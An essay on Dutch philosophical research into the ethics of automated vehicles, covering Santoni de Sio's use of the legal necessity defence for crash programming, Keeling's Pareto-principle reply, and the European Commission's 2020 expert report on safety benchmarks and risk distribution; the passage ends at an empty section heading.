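# Delft and Eindhoven research on the ethics of automated driving, and the European Commission's 2020 expert report

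## The Dutch researchers and the origins of the EU report

Automated vehicles have hardware and software that can do some or all of the driving. Since about 2014, philosophers, lawyers and engineers have debated how these vehicles should behave when a crash is unavoidable and who should be held responsible for the harm they cause. Philosophers at two Dutch technical universities, in Delft and Eindhoven, joined the debate early. One of them, Filippo Santoni de Sio, later became rapporteur (the member who reports on a group's work) of an expert group advising the European Commission. The group's 20 recommendations came out on 18 September 2020 as *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). A connected and automated vehicle (CAV) is an automated vehicle that also sends or receives data wirelessly.

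### The researchers

The four Dutch technical universities (Delft, Eindhoven, Twente and Wageningen) run a joint centre, the 4TU.Centre for Ethics and Technology (4TU.Ethics). The centre describes itself as a community of researchers. It holds conferences, runs a graduate school and tries to bring moral values into engineering while a technology is still being developed. In January 2022 its network included about eighty active researchers, and its directorship rotated among the universities, according to 4TU.Federation's *Marcel Verweij (WUR) new Scientific Director 4TU.Ethics* (2022). Only a handful of these researchers are relevant to automated driving.

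Jeroen van den Hoven, professor of ethics and technology at Delft, was the centre's founding scientific director from 2007 to 2013. He also founded the Dutch Research Council's programme on responsible innovation and chaired it until 2016, according to WHO's biography *Professor Jeroen van den Hoven*. Santoni de Sio came to Delft in 2012, after a doctorate in Turin, and stayed until 2024. He is now a full professor in the philosophy and ethics group at Eindhoven, according to Eindhoven University of Technology's profile *Filippo Santoni de Sio*. Eindhoven's repository lists *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity* (2017), his article on what programmers of such vehicles can learn from criminal law, but he wrote it in Delft.

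From 2017 to 2020, Filippo Santoni de Sio co-directed a research project on "meaningful human control" over automated driving, funded by the Dutch Research Council, according to TU Delft's page *Dr. Filippo Santoni de Sio*. He and Giulio Mecacci, a philosopher of mind and technology, were colleagues in Delft when they published *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019). Mecacci is now an associate professor at Radboud University, according to 4TU.Ethics' page *Giulio Mecacci*.

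Two people who have since left did most of the Eindhoven research. Sven Nyholm was an assistant professor there from 2015 to 2019, then went to Utrecht, and has held a chair in the ethics of artificial intelligence in Munich since 2023, according to LMU Munich's *Prof. Dr. Sven Nyholm*. Jilles Smids received a doctorate from Eindhoven in March 2018 with *Persuasive technology, allocation of control, and mobility* (Smids, 2018). Smids later moved to Erasmus MC, a university hospital, to work on the ethics of expensive cancer therapies, though Erasmus MC's *Jilles Smids* still lists traffic ethics as a field of expertise.

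### Levels of automation and the crash dilemma

Engineers classify automated vehicles on a scale from the standards body SAE International. At level 1, the system controls either steering or speed. At level 2, it controls both in certain situations, but the driver must keep watching the road. At level 3, the driver can look away, but the system detects when it is reaching its limits and alerts the driver early enough to take over. At level 4, the system handles every situation within a defined use, such as a motorway trip or a shuttle route. At level 5, it handles the entire journey and needs no driver. The European Commission described these levels in *On the road to automated mobility* (2018) and reported that levels 1 and 2 were already on sale and that companies were testing levels 3 and 4.

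A level means little without the operational design domain, the conditions the system's makers designed it for, such as road type, weather, area and time of day. A level 4 car might drive itself well on mapped motorways in daylight but be unfit for a village street in the rain. Bonnefon and colleagues count vehicles at all five levels as CAVs, so many of their recommendations concern cars with a person at the wheel.

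They define a dilemma as a critical situation in which a CAV will inevitably harm at least one road user or group, and its behaviour determines which. The definition doesn't require anyone to have chosen the victim in advance. For example, a car that brakes in a straight line is in a dilemma if swerving would have spared the person ahead but hit someone else.

Scholars began to write about such cases in 2014. Santoni de Sio (2021), in *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles*, traces the debate to popular and academic articles by Jason Millar, Patrick Lin and others. In a typical case, the car can hit a wall, injuring or killing its occupants, or swerve into somebody else. The questions are who the car should hit and who should decide, whether the programmer, the owner or the manufacturer. Some versions set an old person against a young one, or a motorcyclist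 with a helmet against one without. The cases were modelled on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one. The articles were also meant to show, more generally, that technical design is never neutral, since every design favours some people and uses over others.

The social psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues at MIT then put similar scenarios online in the Moral Machine experiment and asked the public to judge them. Huge numbers of people took part, the press covered it widely, and more philosophy papers followed. By 2016 critics had begun to respond, and Nyholm and Smids in Eindhoven were among the first to question the comparison with trolley cases. Others wrote about inequality, human control and the distribution of risk.

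Actual crashes strengthened the critics' case. On 7 May 2016, a driver using cruise control and automatic lane keeping in a Tesla Model S died when the car passed beneath a semitrailer near Williston, Florida. According to the first official account, the car faced no choice between victims. The crash raised the more ordinary question of how a person and a partly automated car can share the driving safely.

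### The white paper of 2016

That question was already central to a paper that Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch road authority, had commissioned from Delft. Santoni de Sio was still writing the paper, *Ethics and Self-driving Cars* (2016), when the Tesla crash happened, and he added an appendix on the crash. The Dutch infrastructure ministry had previously divided the ethics of self-driving cars into three levels: how a vehicle behaves, how traffic is to be regulated, and what happens to society. Santoni de Sio accepted the division but warned against working through the levels in order, from vehicle to society. He argued that officials can hardly judge even a small technical choice without a view of what automated driving is for.

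He objected that the crash dilemmas presuppose one particular future, with fully autonomous cars in mixed traffic and a single agent free to decide on the programming, and that they address only one controversial question within that future. He granted that the thought experiments had made people aware of the ethics of driving, but he did not think they offered a method. He advised keeping several futures open, studying more than emergencies, and designing vehicles and roads so that dilemmas do not arise.

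He instead proposed responsible innovation, a method he took largely from van den Hoven. It means building shared values into a technology during development, while it can still be changed. Engineers, philosophers, officials and the people affected work together from an early stage. They identify as many of the relevant values as they can and turn each into a design requirement, for laws and institutions as well as machines. For example, if a car may hand control back to its driver, respecting human responsibility requires a display that makes the situation clear, enough time for the driver to regain awareness of the road, and perhaps new driver training and licences. Advocates hope that good design will sometimes remove seemingly unavoidable conflicts between values.

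Santoni de Sio expected a human driver or supervisor to remain involved in some way for the following 10 to 15 years. In one route he described, ordinary cars would gain an automated mode for suitable roads. In the other, small driverless pods, already running at low speed on separate tracks, would spread into mixed traffic under remote supervision. He was wary of going straight to full automation because he thought developers would have to let the cars learn on public roads, which he compared to introducing medicines by trial and error. But a realistic test needs a real city, and testing among real people is wrong until the technology is safe enough. His solution was the "special zone", which several Japanese cities had created for robots. This is a marked part of the real world with adjusted rules, warnings for those who enter, and possibly its own insurance.

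The white paper contains a hard case for responsible innovation, in which values cannot be reconciled. Suppose automated cars reduce total deaths by saving many drivers and passengers, but kill slightly more pedestrians. Santoni de Sio objected that pedestrians have a right not to be sacrificed for motorists, and that scaring people away from walking and cycling defeats the policy's own purpose. Yet he conceded that public authorities, unlike private citizens, may legitimately burden one group for the public good, so individual rights might not settle the matter. Responsible innovation helps people notice such conflicts early, which is valuable, but resolving them requires moral or legal argument.

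### From Frankfurt to the expert group

European governments took up the subject in 2017. On 14 and 15 September, transport ministers, the Commission and industry met in Frankfurt for the second in a series of high-level meetings on automated driving. The resulting plan had three themes, according to CLEPA's *Action plan for connected and automated driving* (2017): cross-border testing, the use of data, and a third that combined public awareness, social impact and ethics. After the meeting, member states set up an Ethics Task Force, which recommended moving the discussion of ethics to the European level.

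Bonnefon and colleagues present their group as the result of that recommendation, but the dates don't quite fit. The task force delivered its report in June 2018, according to *Conclusions from the 4th HLM CAD / Helsinki*, a document from a later meeting in the same series. The Commission had already announced the expert group in a communication dated 17 May 2018. Either the Commission received the advice before the written report, or it had come to the same idea on its own.

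In the communication, the European Commission expected the first driverless vehicles on the market by 2020, for specific driving conditions, and thought they could be commonplace by 2030. It hoped for fewer deaths, lower emissions and better transport for people who cannot drive, but warned that technology alone would not deliver all this. On ethics, it singled out how a vehicle should react when an accident cannot be avoided and the criteria behind its decision. Philosophy articles had discussed this crash dilemma four years earlier.

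The group started work in June 2019 and finished its manuscript in June 2020. Santoni de Sio lists the disciplines of its 14 members. Bonnefon, of the Moral Machine, chaired the group. The rapporteur was a moral philosopher, as were David Černý, John Danaher and Stavroula Tsinorema. Nathalie Devillier and Sandra Wachter were lawyers, and Tatiana Kovacikova, Miloš Mladenović, Paula Palade and Nick Reed were transport engineers. The other members were the data scientist Veronica Johansson, the traffic psychologist Marieke Martens and the social scientist Karolina Zawieska.

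The group was independent only in a limited sense. Members spoke for themselves, not for the Commission or their employers, and the Commission disclaimed responsibility for their views. But the Commission created the group, its research directorate supervised the work, and officials chose the members from a database of experts who had answered an open call. The Commission's register entry, reproduced in Parlementaire Monitor's *Horizon 2020 Commission Expert Group to advise on specific ethical issues* (2019), lists the group as informal and temporary. According to the entry, the group was to address concerns "essential for securing public acceptance and trust" and to assist in a safe, sustainable and efficient transition to automated mobility. This mandate left little room to question whether Europe should want that transition at all.

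The expert group showed some independence in criticising what it called the "solutionist" story, in which the benefits of connected and automated vehicles arrive by themselves once the technology does. It adopted responsible innovation as its approach. Dutch influence on this choice is on record, since the group lists Santoni de Sio's white paper among seven key documents and Santoni de Sio was its rapporteur. However, the list also includes the guidelines of a German ethics commission and the task force's report, and several of the listed documents favour responsible innovation too. The report had 14 authors, so this evidence is not enough to credit any particular recommendation to Delft.

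### Principles and scope

The group took eight guiding principles from the EU Treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. It endorsed them without arguing for them.

- **Non-maleficence:** CAVs must not increase the risk of harm to road users compared with manual driving.
- **Beneficence:** they should also do people some good, above all by improving mobility, as long as this is consistent with non-maleficence.
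- **Dignity:** nobody may sacrifice a person's fundamental rights for other social goods.
- **Personal autonomy:** people should keep control over their movements, free of unreasonable restrictions and hidden marketing.
- **Responsibility:** individuals and institutions need clear standards and a fair chance to meet them.
- **Justice:** developers should reduce the differences in exposure to harm between kinds of road user, and everyone should have equal access to mobility.
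- **Solidarity:** society should protect vulnerable people, for example by sharing crash data with safety agencies.
- **Inclusive deliberation:** those affected, including the wider public, should help decide what the principles require in a given case, especially when they conflict.

Inclusive deliberation is a demanding standard for the group's own procedure. The group held six formal meetings, including a workshop where researchers, policymakers, associations and industry experts could propose changes to a draft. This was real consultation, but it fell short of a debate with the public. Bonnefon and colleagues asked for further meetings and continual public deliberation after publication.

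The 20 recommendations fill three chapters. Six concern road safety, risk and dilemmas; nine concern data and algorithms, including privacy, fairness and whether people can understand a system's decisions; and five concern responsibility. The group wrote for policymakers, researchers, and the companies that make or deploy CAVs. Only one recommendation addresses dilemmas, although they were prominent in the Commission's communication. The members said such cases were rare and not the most urgent safety issue, since lower levels of automation may cause serious problems more often.

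The report's recommendations were not binding. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New recommendations for a safe and ethical transition towards driverless mobility published* (2020), Mariya Gabriel, the commissioner for research, welcomed the report and encouraged its readers to act on it. The expert group's members wrote that some recommendations might serve as a basis for new regulation, and that companies and officials would have to work out the specific tools for their own fields.

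They also left out environmental sustainability, the future of employment and the accessibility of transport. They considered these subjects at least as important as the ones they covered, and said they had chosen based on the group's expertise and the limited time. As the group described its principles, beneficence includes a more sustainable transport system and justice includes equal access to mobility, but a manufacturer or ministry that accepts both aims will find little in the report's chapters on how to achieve them.

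## Necessity as a guide to programming unavoidable crashes

In his 2017 article on killing by automated vehicles, Santoni de Sio accepts the crash dilemma as posed and asks how programmers should settle it in advance. He looks for guidance in necessity, the legal defence for a normally criminal act committed to avoid a greater evil. Some critics think programming a vehicle is too unlike a trolley case for such dilemmas to matter much. Keeling (2019) rejects this view in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*.

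### Starting from the law

Bonnefon and others had already surveyed the public about unavoidable crashes, and engineers had begun to turn moral theories into software, for instance by having a vehicle minimise harm while always trying not to hit a person. Santoni de Sio thought neither approach could yet guide a manufacturer, because the public disagrees about these cases and so do philosophers.

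Judges also disagree about morality, but they still have to decide cases. Santoni de Sio followed the philosopher J. L. Austin's suggestion that legal reasoning can clarify hard philosophical questions because lawyers deal with real cases, need clear answers and don't start from a philosophical theory. He also cited the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who described legal rules as reasonable compromises between conflicting principles and interests. Santoni de Sio wanted to find the principles behind the English and American necessity cases and see which of them could apply to programming, without treating the law as the final authority.

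First he had to show that necessity could apply to programmers at all. Lawyers distinguish a justification, which makes an act lawful, from an excuse, which leaves it wrongful but frees the person from blame. Some courts have treated necessity as an excuse, reasoning that extreme danger overwhelmed the person's will. A programmer cannot claim this, because she decides calmly, months before any crash, and is in no danger herself. If necessity were only an excuse for people under pressure, it would always be wrong to program a vehicle to harm anyone.

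Santoni de Sio answered that judges have accepted necessity for deliberate decisions too. His main example is the Court of Appeal's *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2001), usually called *Re A*, in which English judges allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins although the operation would certainly kill one of them. The judgment supports him on the main point, because Lord Justice Brooke held that necessity does not require an emergency and distinguished it from "duress of circumstances", in which danger overwhelms a person's will. But Brooke also said that English criminal law draws no clear-cut line between justification and excuse. Although either defence leads to an acquittal, the difference matters a great deal to a programmer, who needs to know beforehand whether an instruction is lawful.

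### The argument for saving the greater number

Santoni de Sio argues against what he calls the simple utilitarian reading of necessity. On this reading, people who must choose between two evils ought to choose the lesser, and intentionally killing one person is a lesser evil than intentionally killing several, so anyone who must do one or the other ought to kill the one.

There is a good case for this reading. The philosopher John Harris argued in 1975 that if morality and law exist to protect lives, and nobody can protect them all, people should at least be allowed to save as many as possible. American law sometimes describes necessity as a "choice of evils", and some eminent scholars defend that description. In surveys, many people did not object to a vehicle that would swerve and kill a bystander to save a larger group. Unlike somebody in a lifeboat, a programmer does not know who the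 victims will be, so she can also argue that a rule that kills fewer people makes everyone safer in advance, if everyone is equally likely to be in the larger group.

Glanville Williams, one of the legal writers whom the Court of Appeal discussed, partly supported this. He thought that a pilot whose engine had failed would be right to crash-land in a street, killing a few pedestrians, rather than in a crowded stadium. However, that pilot will kill somebody either way and can only reduce the number. Williams thought that whether anyone may deliberately kill a person for calculated reasons was a different and harder question.

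### Two precedents

*R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884) concerned two sailors from the wrecked yacht *Mignonette* who, on their twentieth day at sea with almost nothing to eat or drink, killed the ship's boy and survived by eating him. Five judges held that necessity was no defence and that the killing was murder. Lord Coleridge asked who was to judge this kind of necessity and how anyone could compare the value of lives. The sailors had chosen the youngest and weakest person aboard, and Coleridge saw no reason why killing the boy was more necessary than killing one of the men. Santoni de Sio reads the case as forbidding the intentional killing of an innocent person who threatens nobody.

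The court in *Re A* made a narrow exception. Mary, the weaker twin, had a heart and lungs that barely worked, and she depended on blood that her sister Jodie pumped through a shared artery. (Both names are the court's pseudonyms.) Doctors expected the strain to kill both girls within three to six months, or perhaps a little longer. Separation would give Jodie a good chance of a fairly normal life but kill Mary within minutes. The parents refused consent, so the hospital asked the court whether it could lawfully operate, and all three judges said it could.

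Santoni de Sio gives Jodie a 94% chance of surviving the operation, while Geoff Keeling, who replied to him in 2018, gives 90%. Neither man's argument depends on the difference, but the Court of Appeal supports the higher figure. The twins' hospital estimated a mortality of 6% for planned surgery, and specialists at Great Ormond Street Hospital put the overall risk of death at 1–2%. Keeling may have been thinking of the 80–90% chance that the twins would die within about six months without surgery.

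Their accounts of the legal test matter more. Santoni de Sio identifies three features that made the killing lawful: Mary was involuntarily preventing Jodie's survival, she would soon have died anyway, and a public authority had given permission. Keeling attributes these conditions to Brooke, but Brooke's list, which he took from the Victorian judge Sir James Stephen, is different. The act must be needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, it must go no further than reasonably necessary, and the harm done must not be disproportionate to the harm avoided. Read alone, that list might let a programmer sacrifice one person to save five. Lord Justice Ward's limits would rule this out, because he confined the case to situations in which one person's continued existence will inevitably kill another within a short time and the first can never live independently. Santoni de Sio's first two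 conditions are close to Ward's. Neither judge made official permission a formal condition, although Brooke was reassured that doctors could almost always ask a court first.

Santoni de Sio invented a traffic accident to match the precedents, and it shows how little killing they would permit. Six vehicles are on a high bridge, and one of them, out of control with only a toddler inside, is about to push the others off and fall with them. One of the other five is automated, and it can save itself and the remaining four by knocking the toddler's vehicle off alone. He thinks a programmer who had instructed the vehicle to do this might escape a murder conviction. She could also argue that she had never aimed at any particular person, but he thinks she could still be charged with manslaughter. He did not expect vehicles to be able to recognise such a situation any time soon.

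### Comparing the value of lives

Lord Coleridge's question about measuring lives is known as the problem of incommensurability. Santoni de Sio distinguishes conceptual, epistemic and moral versions of it.

On the conceptual reading, there is no objective scale on which to compare lives. The legal scholar George Christie pointed out that people cannot even say whether a van Gogh is worth more than a Bible that a religious family has handed down for generations. On the epistemic reading, a scale may exist, but people in an emergency lack the information, time or ability to apply it. They also cannot foresee the long-term effects of letting people break the law's most basic rules. On the moral reading, each person has a right to life that others must respect, whatever a comparison of lives would show.

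Better computing could help only with the epistemic problem. It would not create a scale if none exists, or override anyone's rights. A vehicle might in principle combine data on people's age, health, work and family, much as insurers do, and calculate faster than any driver. Even then, its makers would struggle to predict the cumulative effects of their policy, such as whether people would feel less safe or whether the same groups would repeatedly lose out.

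The conceptual version is weaker than it looks, because a utilitarian program can count each life as one without rating anybody's worth. An opponent must then either deny that five deaths are worse than one, which is hard to believe, or argue that saving more people doesn't entitle anyone to kill, which is the moral version. So the case against the simple utilitarian reading rests mostly on the right to life.

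Christie noted that this right affects other people, since third parties may lawfully assist a justified act and nobody may lawfully resist it. If diverting a trolley onto one person were justified, the victim's family would have no right to stop it, and bystanders could hold them back by force. A committed utilitarian can accept this, but many people who would divert the trolley might hesitate to do so.

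### What programmers may and may not do

Santoni de Sio ends with nine tentative conclusions, three of which are about killing. Because necessity can be a justification, it might in principle be permissible in some circumstances to program a vehicle to kill. But programming it to systematically hit people who would otherwise not have been involved in the accident seems unacceptable, even if this would save more lives. Deliberately targeting another automated vehicle might be permissible only in very rare conditions, like those on the bridge.

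His fourth conclusion is that programmers may, and perhaps must, have the vehicle damage property to avoid hurting people, even if doing so wrecks the vehicle. In *Ruiz v Forman* (1974), for example, a court cleared a lorry driver who had damaged someone's property to avoid a collision.

The fifth concerns passengers. In *United States v Holmes* (1842), a ship's crew had thrown 14 passengers out of an overloaded lifeboat. The judge told the jury that sailors who were not needed to work the boat had no right to save themselves by sacrificing passengers. Likewise, the operator of an automated bus may not protect its own staff on board by endangering passengers. Manufacturers also owe their customers protection, but unlike a sailor who sacrifices himself for his passengers, a manufacturer would be sacrificing somebody else. Its contract with a customer gives it no right to endanger a pedestrian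 who never signed it.

Sixth, industry custom and private contracts cannot settle these questions, because a victim's consent does not make a killing lawful. Santoni de Sio allows one possible exception, for well-informed passengers who agree to ride in a vehicle that would drive into a wall rather than hit others, but he doubts that anyone would freely sign such a contract.

Seventh, a vehicle may not target a pedestrian or cyclist when it could hit another vehicle instead, however careless that person has been. In *Goddard and Walker v Greenwood* (2003), a pedestrian who had crossed against the lights was 80% liable for his own injuries, but the driver still had to pay the other 20%. In criminal law, a victim's negligence is no defence unless it was the sole cause of the death. Programmers therefore may not make vehicles target cyclists who have strayed from the bike lane, or motorcyclists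 without helmets.

Eighth, the vehicle may not choose which car to hit based on how safe each car is. Aiming for the sturdier car might reduce injuries in one crash, but its occupants took the same risk as other motorists. The policy could also discourage people from buying safe cars and so cause more deaths in the long run.

Finally, a public authority, preferably an elected one, should decide when vehicles may deliberately target anyone. Companies might abuse that power or gradually extend it to less clear cases, and citizens who disagree need a legitimate way to reach a decision. The authority could give manufacturers binding rules, or go further and run a central traffic system that manages emergencies.

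These conclusions don't settle one of the most obvious dilemmas, in which the vehicle can save its passenger only by hitting a pedestrian. Santoni de Sio says the duty to spare the pedestrian is probably strong enough to require the passenger's death. He then says manufacturers should not be allowed to program vehicles to sacrifice their passengers, and calls for roads and vehicles that make the situation very unlikely. That is sensible, but programmers still need to know what the vehicle should do if the situation occurs.

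Some criminal lawyers give a firmer answer, drawing on section 34 of the German Criminal Code. They base necessity on solidarity, which occasionally requires people to tolerate a small loss to protect a much weightier interest of someone else. Solidarity doesn't require anyone to die for a stranger, so a vehicle whose brakes have failed may not mount the pavement and kill a pedestrian to save its passenger. These lawyers also reject the lesser-evil principle, because it adds up the losses of separate people as if they belonged to one person. But they disagree with Santoni de Sio on fault, since they would allow the vehicle to shift a danger onto someone fully responsible for it.

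### Keeling's reply

Keeling thought the law could help, but not in the way Santoni de Sio had used it. He distinguished two aims the legal method might have. On the wide reading, it should settle which moral principles are correct. Santoni de Sio has then only added another position to the dispute. Utilitarians do not recognise a right to life or the problem of incommensurability, and he gives them no reason to. On the narrow reading, the law should bring people to agree on how to program vehicles even though they still disagree about principles. The same difficulty arises here, because Santoni de Sio's answer relies on principles that utilitarians reject.

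Keeling therefore looked for a rule that each side could accept for its own reasons. His restricted Pareto principle covers collisions in which harm to at least one person is unavoidable and the program affects who suffers it. If exactly one possible outcome is Pareto efficient, programming the vehicle to bring it about is justified, other things being equal. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no available alternative would leave everyone at least as well off and somebody better off.

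In his example, an automated vehicle rounds a blind bend on a narrow country road at a safe speed and meets a speeding car head-on. It can brake or swerve off the road. Treating the likely results as certain gives this table:

| Option | Passenger in the automated vehicle | Driver of the other car |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | Dies | Dies |
| Swerve | Dies | Lives |

Swerving leaves the passenger no worse off than braking would, and the other driver survives. This is the only efficient outcome, so the principle permits swerving.

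Utilitarians can agree because swerving produces the most welfare. Contractualists, who ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a rule, can agree because nobody would do better under the alternative. Many deontologists, who believe that duties and rights limit the pursuit of good results, can agree because the passenger would die either way and nobody has to compare the value of her life with the driver's.

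This agreement is limited. Suppose that staying on course kills the passenger and spares a pedestrian, while swerving kills the pedestrian and spares the passenger. Each outcome is better for one person and worse for the other, so both are efficient and the principle can't be used to choose between them. The same is true if one option kills ten people and the other kills one, the choice that divides utilitarians from their opponents. If swerving in the head-on collision would also break a bystander's leg, braking would be better for the bystander, so the principle would no longer recommend saving the driver's life. Keeling calls his answer partial and does not claim that every other choice is wrong.

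Keeling's principle also fits *Re A* less well than he suggests. He says that separation was the only efficient outcome, but it deprived Mary of the months she would otherwise have lived. She was no worse off only if those months were worth nothing to her. Lord Justice Robert Walker came close to saying so, but the other two judges in the Court of Appeal held that the operation was not in Mary's best interests, partly because it would end her life early. The principle may suit car crashes better than the case he drew it from, since crash victims would usually die within moments of each other either way.

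### Law as a way to settle policy

Keeling's objection assumes that the law has to answer a moral question. If it only has to provide a public rule for people who will go on disagreeing, a utilitarian could accept a ban on sacrificing bystanders without believing in a right to life, much as she obeys a tax law she voted against. Manufacturers need a common rule, and she can vote out the legislators who made it. Keeling allows that the law might settle the design question once practical reasons count as well as moral ones. The judges in *Re A* saw their job similarly. Ward said that his was "a court of law, not of morals", and Brooke said that the court was not equipped to choose between competing philosophies.

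Keeling's objection therefore does not defeat the legal method as a way of making policy. But this defence of the method supports whatever rule the legislature adopts. If a parliament told manufacturers to minimise deaths, believers in a right to life would have the same reason to comply. To show that parliament should protect bystanders instead, Santoni de Sio would need to defend the right to life itself, and Keeling's objection still holds against that.

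Necessity is also hard to turn into rules for future cases. In 1883, Stephen imagined a ship that could avoid hitting another ship only by running down a small boat, much like the modern crash dilemma. He thought breaking the law might be right in some emergencies, but that nobody could define them beforehand and a jury would have to judge them afterwards. Programmers, however, must decide how a car will respond before the crash happens. A legislature could write the rules in advance, as Santoni de Sio wanted, but it would find few precedents to follow.

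Santoni de Sio does not seem to have answered Keeling directly, although the two later wrote together about risk and human control in automated driving. In his 2021 account of the EU report, Santoni de Sio answered the general objection that people disagree about which values to build into technology by arguing that society has already adopted the expert group's guiding principles, since they come from EU law. This resembles the policy defence, with EU law in place of English and American precedents, but principles as broad as dignity and justice give even less guidance on whom a vehicle should hit. He mentioned necessity there only as the reason human drivers may sometimes break traffic rules, for instance to avoid an accident. The expert group addressed dilemmas in terms of the distribution of risk instead.

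## Safety, risk and data in the report and in later law

### Crash programming and the trolley problem

Santoni de Sio takes the crash dilemma as given in his necessity argument. In Eindhoven, Nyholm and Smids asked whether programming a car for a crash resembles a trolley problem. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), they argued that the two differ in who decides and when, in the role of responsibility, and in what the deciders know.

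Nyholm and Smids concluded that the ethics of risk and uncertainty had more to offer than the trolley literature. The bystander in a trolley case decides alone and on the spot, whereas many people, including engineers, managers and regulators, help to decide well in advance how a car will respond in a crash. Philosophers usually ask readers of a trolley case to set legal and moral responsibility aside, but a carmaker can't do that, because people will want somebody to answer for a real death. The bystander also knows who will die on each track, while a car's software has to estimate whether the shape ahead is a pedestrian, which way she will step and how badly an impact would hurt her.

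The point about many deciders is the weakest, because a committee with a year to think still has to choose a rule and may find the choice as hard as the bystander does. Uncertainty matters more because it changes the options. Engineers decide whether a car leaves a metre or a metre and a half when it overtakes a cyclist, not whether it kills one. Over millions of trips, that choice affects how many cyclists die.

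Keeling rejected this kind of argument in 2019. A trolley case can be useful without resembling a real crash because it isolates one morally relevant factor at a time, and a rule about risk still depends on such factors. For example, a car might impose a small risk on one pedestrian to spare each of its two passengers the same risk. If those risks were certainties, the car would kill the pedestrian to save the passengers. Anyone who accepts the first policy but objects to the second has to explain the difference. Dilemmas are therefore still useful for testing principles, even if they make poor software specifications.

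The expert group also started with risk. It asked how safe the vehicles must be and who should bear the remaining risk, and only then turned to dilemmas.

### The safety benchmark

In Recommendation 1, Bonnefon and colleagues ask manufacturers to ensure that CAVs cause no more physical harm than a benchmark based on conventional driving, and preferably less. They add that no category of road user, such as pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, may face greater risk than under that benchmark. Cleaner air or lighter traffic cannot make up for extra injuries. Each new model and each update must meet the standard on its own, even if the manufacturer's fleet meets it on average.

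Deaths and injuries per kilometre, the obvious measure of safety, can be misleading. Drivers mostly use partial automation on motorways, where crashes are less common, and companies often test in good weather. A new automated car may also have other safety features that the average car lacks. Many crashes go unreported, and investigators may not know whether the automation was switched on.

Fatal crashes are also too rare to show quickly whether a new software version is safer than human drivers. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres in comparable conditions, the software would need to cover about 300 million kilometres without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. By then the manufacturer might have replaced it several times, so it is hard to get solid statistics on each update.

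The expert group proposed also monitoring near-collisions and individual functions, such as traffic-light recognition and lane keeping. These data accumulate faster, but they are useful only if near misses are a good guide to real harm. In October 2026, the European Commission presented some evidence on this to a UN working group, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Researchers used a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test how well simple measures distinguish crashes from normal driving. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. These results are encouraging, but recognising a crash in past data is easier than predicting how many people a new update will injure.

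The group insisted on comparing like with like but did not specify whether "conventional driving" meant all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, or only careful ones. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer transport, welcomed the research but wanted a stronger stance on this point. It had previously called for automated vehicles to be at least as good as most safe drivers, according to ETSC's *Ethics of automated vehicles* (2020). The criticism is fair because a car could be safer than the average driver and still cause deaths that a sober, attentive driver would have avoided. Nobody can apply Recommendation 1 until someone chooses between the two standards.

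The report recommends staged testing, with simulation and closed tracks before public roads, and safeguards such as a safety driver to protect people who never agreed to take part (Recommendation 3). It also recommends that policymakers consider when to change a traffic rule, when to let a human decide whether to break it, and when a CAV may break it for safety and explain why afterwards (Recommendation 4).

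### Sharing the remaining risk

Recommendation 5 concerns groups that suffer more than their share of harm. Researchers would calculate each group's harm-to-exposure ratio, which is its share of road harm divided by its share of the time people spend on the road. If cyclists' ratio is high, manufacturers could make CAVs slow down near them or give them more room, even if other road users then have less. Bonnefon and colleagues describe this as correcting an inequality that partly results from how people drive now, and deny that it values cyclists' safety more highly. The same reasoning could cover children, wheelchair users and people with impaired sight, if the vehicle can detect them reliably.

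There is a limit, however: helping one group may not raise the total harm to another above its current baseline. An invented example shows how strict this is. Suppose that 100 cyclists and 180 car occupants are harmed each year, and that cyclists account for 10% of the hours the two groups spend on the road. A manufacturer can choose between two settings:

| | Cyclists harmed | Occupants harmed | Total | Cyclists' harm-to-exposure ratio |
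|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 180 | 280 | 3.6 |
| Setting A | 60 | 175 | 235 | 2.6 |
| Setting B | 40 | 185 | 225 | 1.8 |

Setting B harms fewer people in total and reduces the inequality more, but it fails because the number of occupants harmed rises above their baseline of 180. Setting A passes. It harms ten fewer occupants than B and twenty more cyclists.

A utilitarian would object to those ten extra victims. The expert group could appeal to its principle of dignity, but it is harder to explain why today's level of harm should be the limit. The experts regard the current distribution of harm as partly unjust, yet under their rule the better-protected road users keep all the safety they now have. Whether a setting passes also depends on how officials define the categories of road users. If they counted drivers and passengers separately, a setting that passed for occupants as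 a whole might fail for drivers or for passengers.

### Dilemmas as a limit case

The expert group treats a dilemma as the extreme end of ordinary risk management. A car passing a parked van continually adjusts its speed and position, and each adjustment shifts small risks among its passenger, a cyclist alongside and anyone who might step into the road. If a child steps out, some of those risks suddenly become large. Engineers may be unable to say when ordinary driving turned into a dilemma.

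Bonnefon and colleagues therefore decline to specify the right outcome of every dilemma. They add that it may be wrong to let a vehicle actively choose which individual to hit, and that the vehicle may be unable to predict the result of each manoeuvre. Under Recommendation 6, the vehicle's behaviour is acceptable by default if it complied with the report's main ethical and legal principles, including those on sharing risk, throughout the events leading up to the crash, and if no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. Developers should record and review such crashes and update the software accordingly.

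Manufacturers and investigators can use this. It also covers a fault that trolley cases leave out, where a car faces a dilemma only because it passed the van too fast.

But programmers still have to specify what the car does when a crash is unavoidable. Two programs might drive identically until that point, when one brakes in a straight line and the other swerves whenever this would save more people, even if it kills a bystander on the pavement. Dilemmas are so rare that both programs might produce nearly the same yearly figures for every group and pass the test of risk distribution. The principle of dignity might rule out the second program, but that would not be a judgment about the distribution of risk. The expert group expected its principles of risk distribution to keep vehicles within basic ethical and legal limits, but did not show that they would. Recommendation 6 is a reasonable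 way to judge manufacturers, but it does not address whom the car should hit.

### EU type approval

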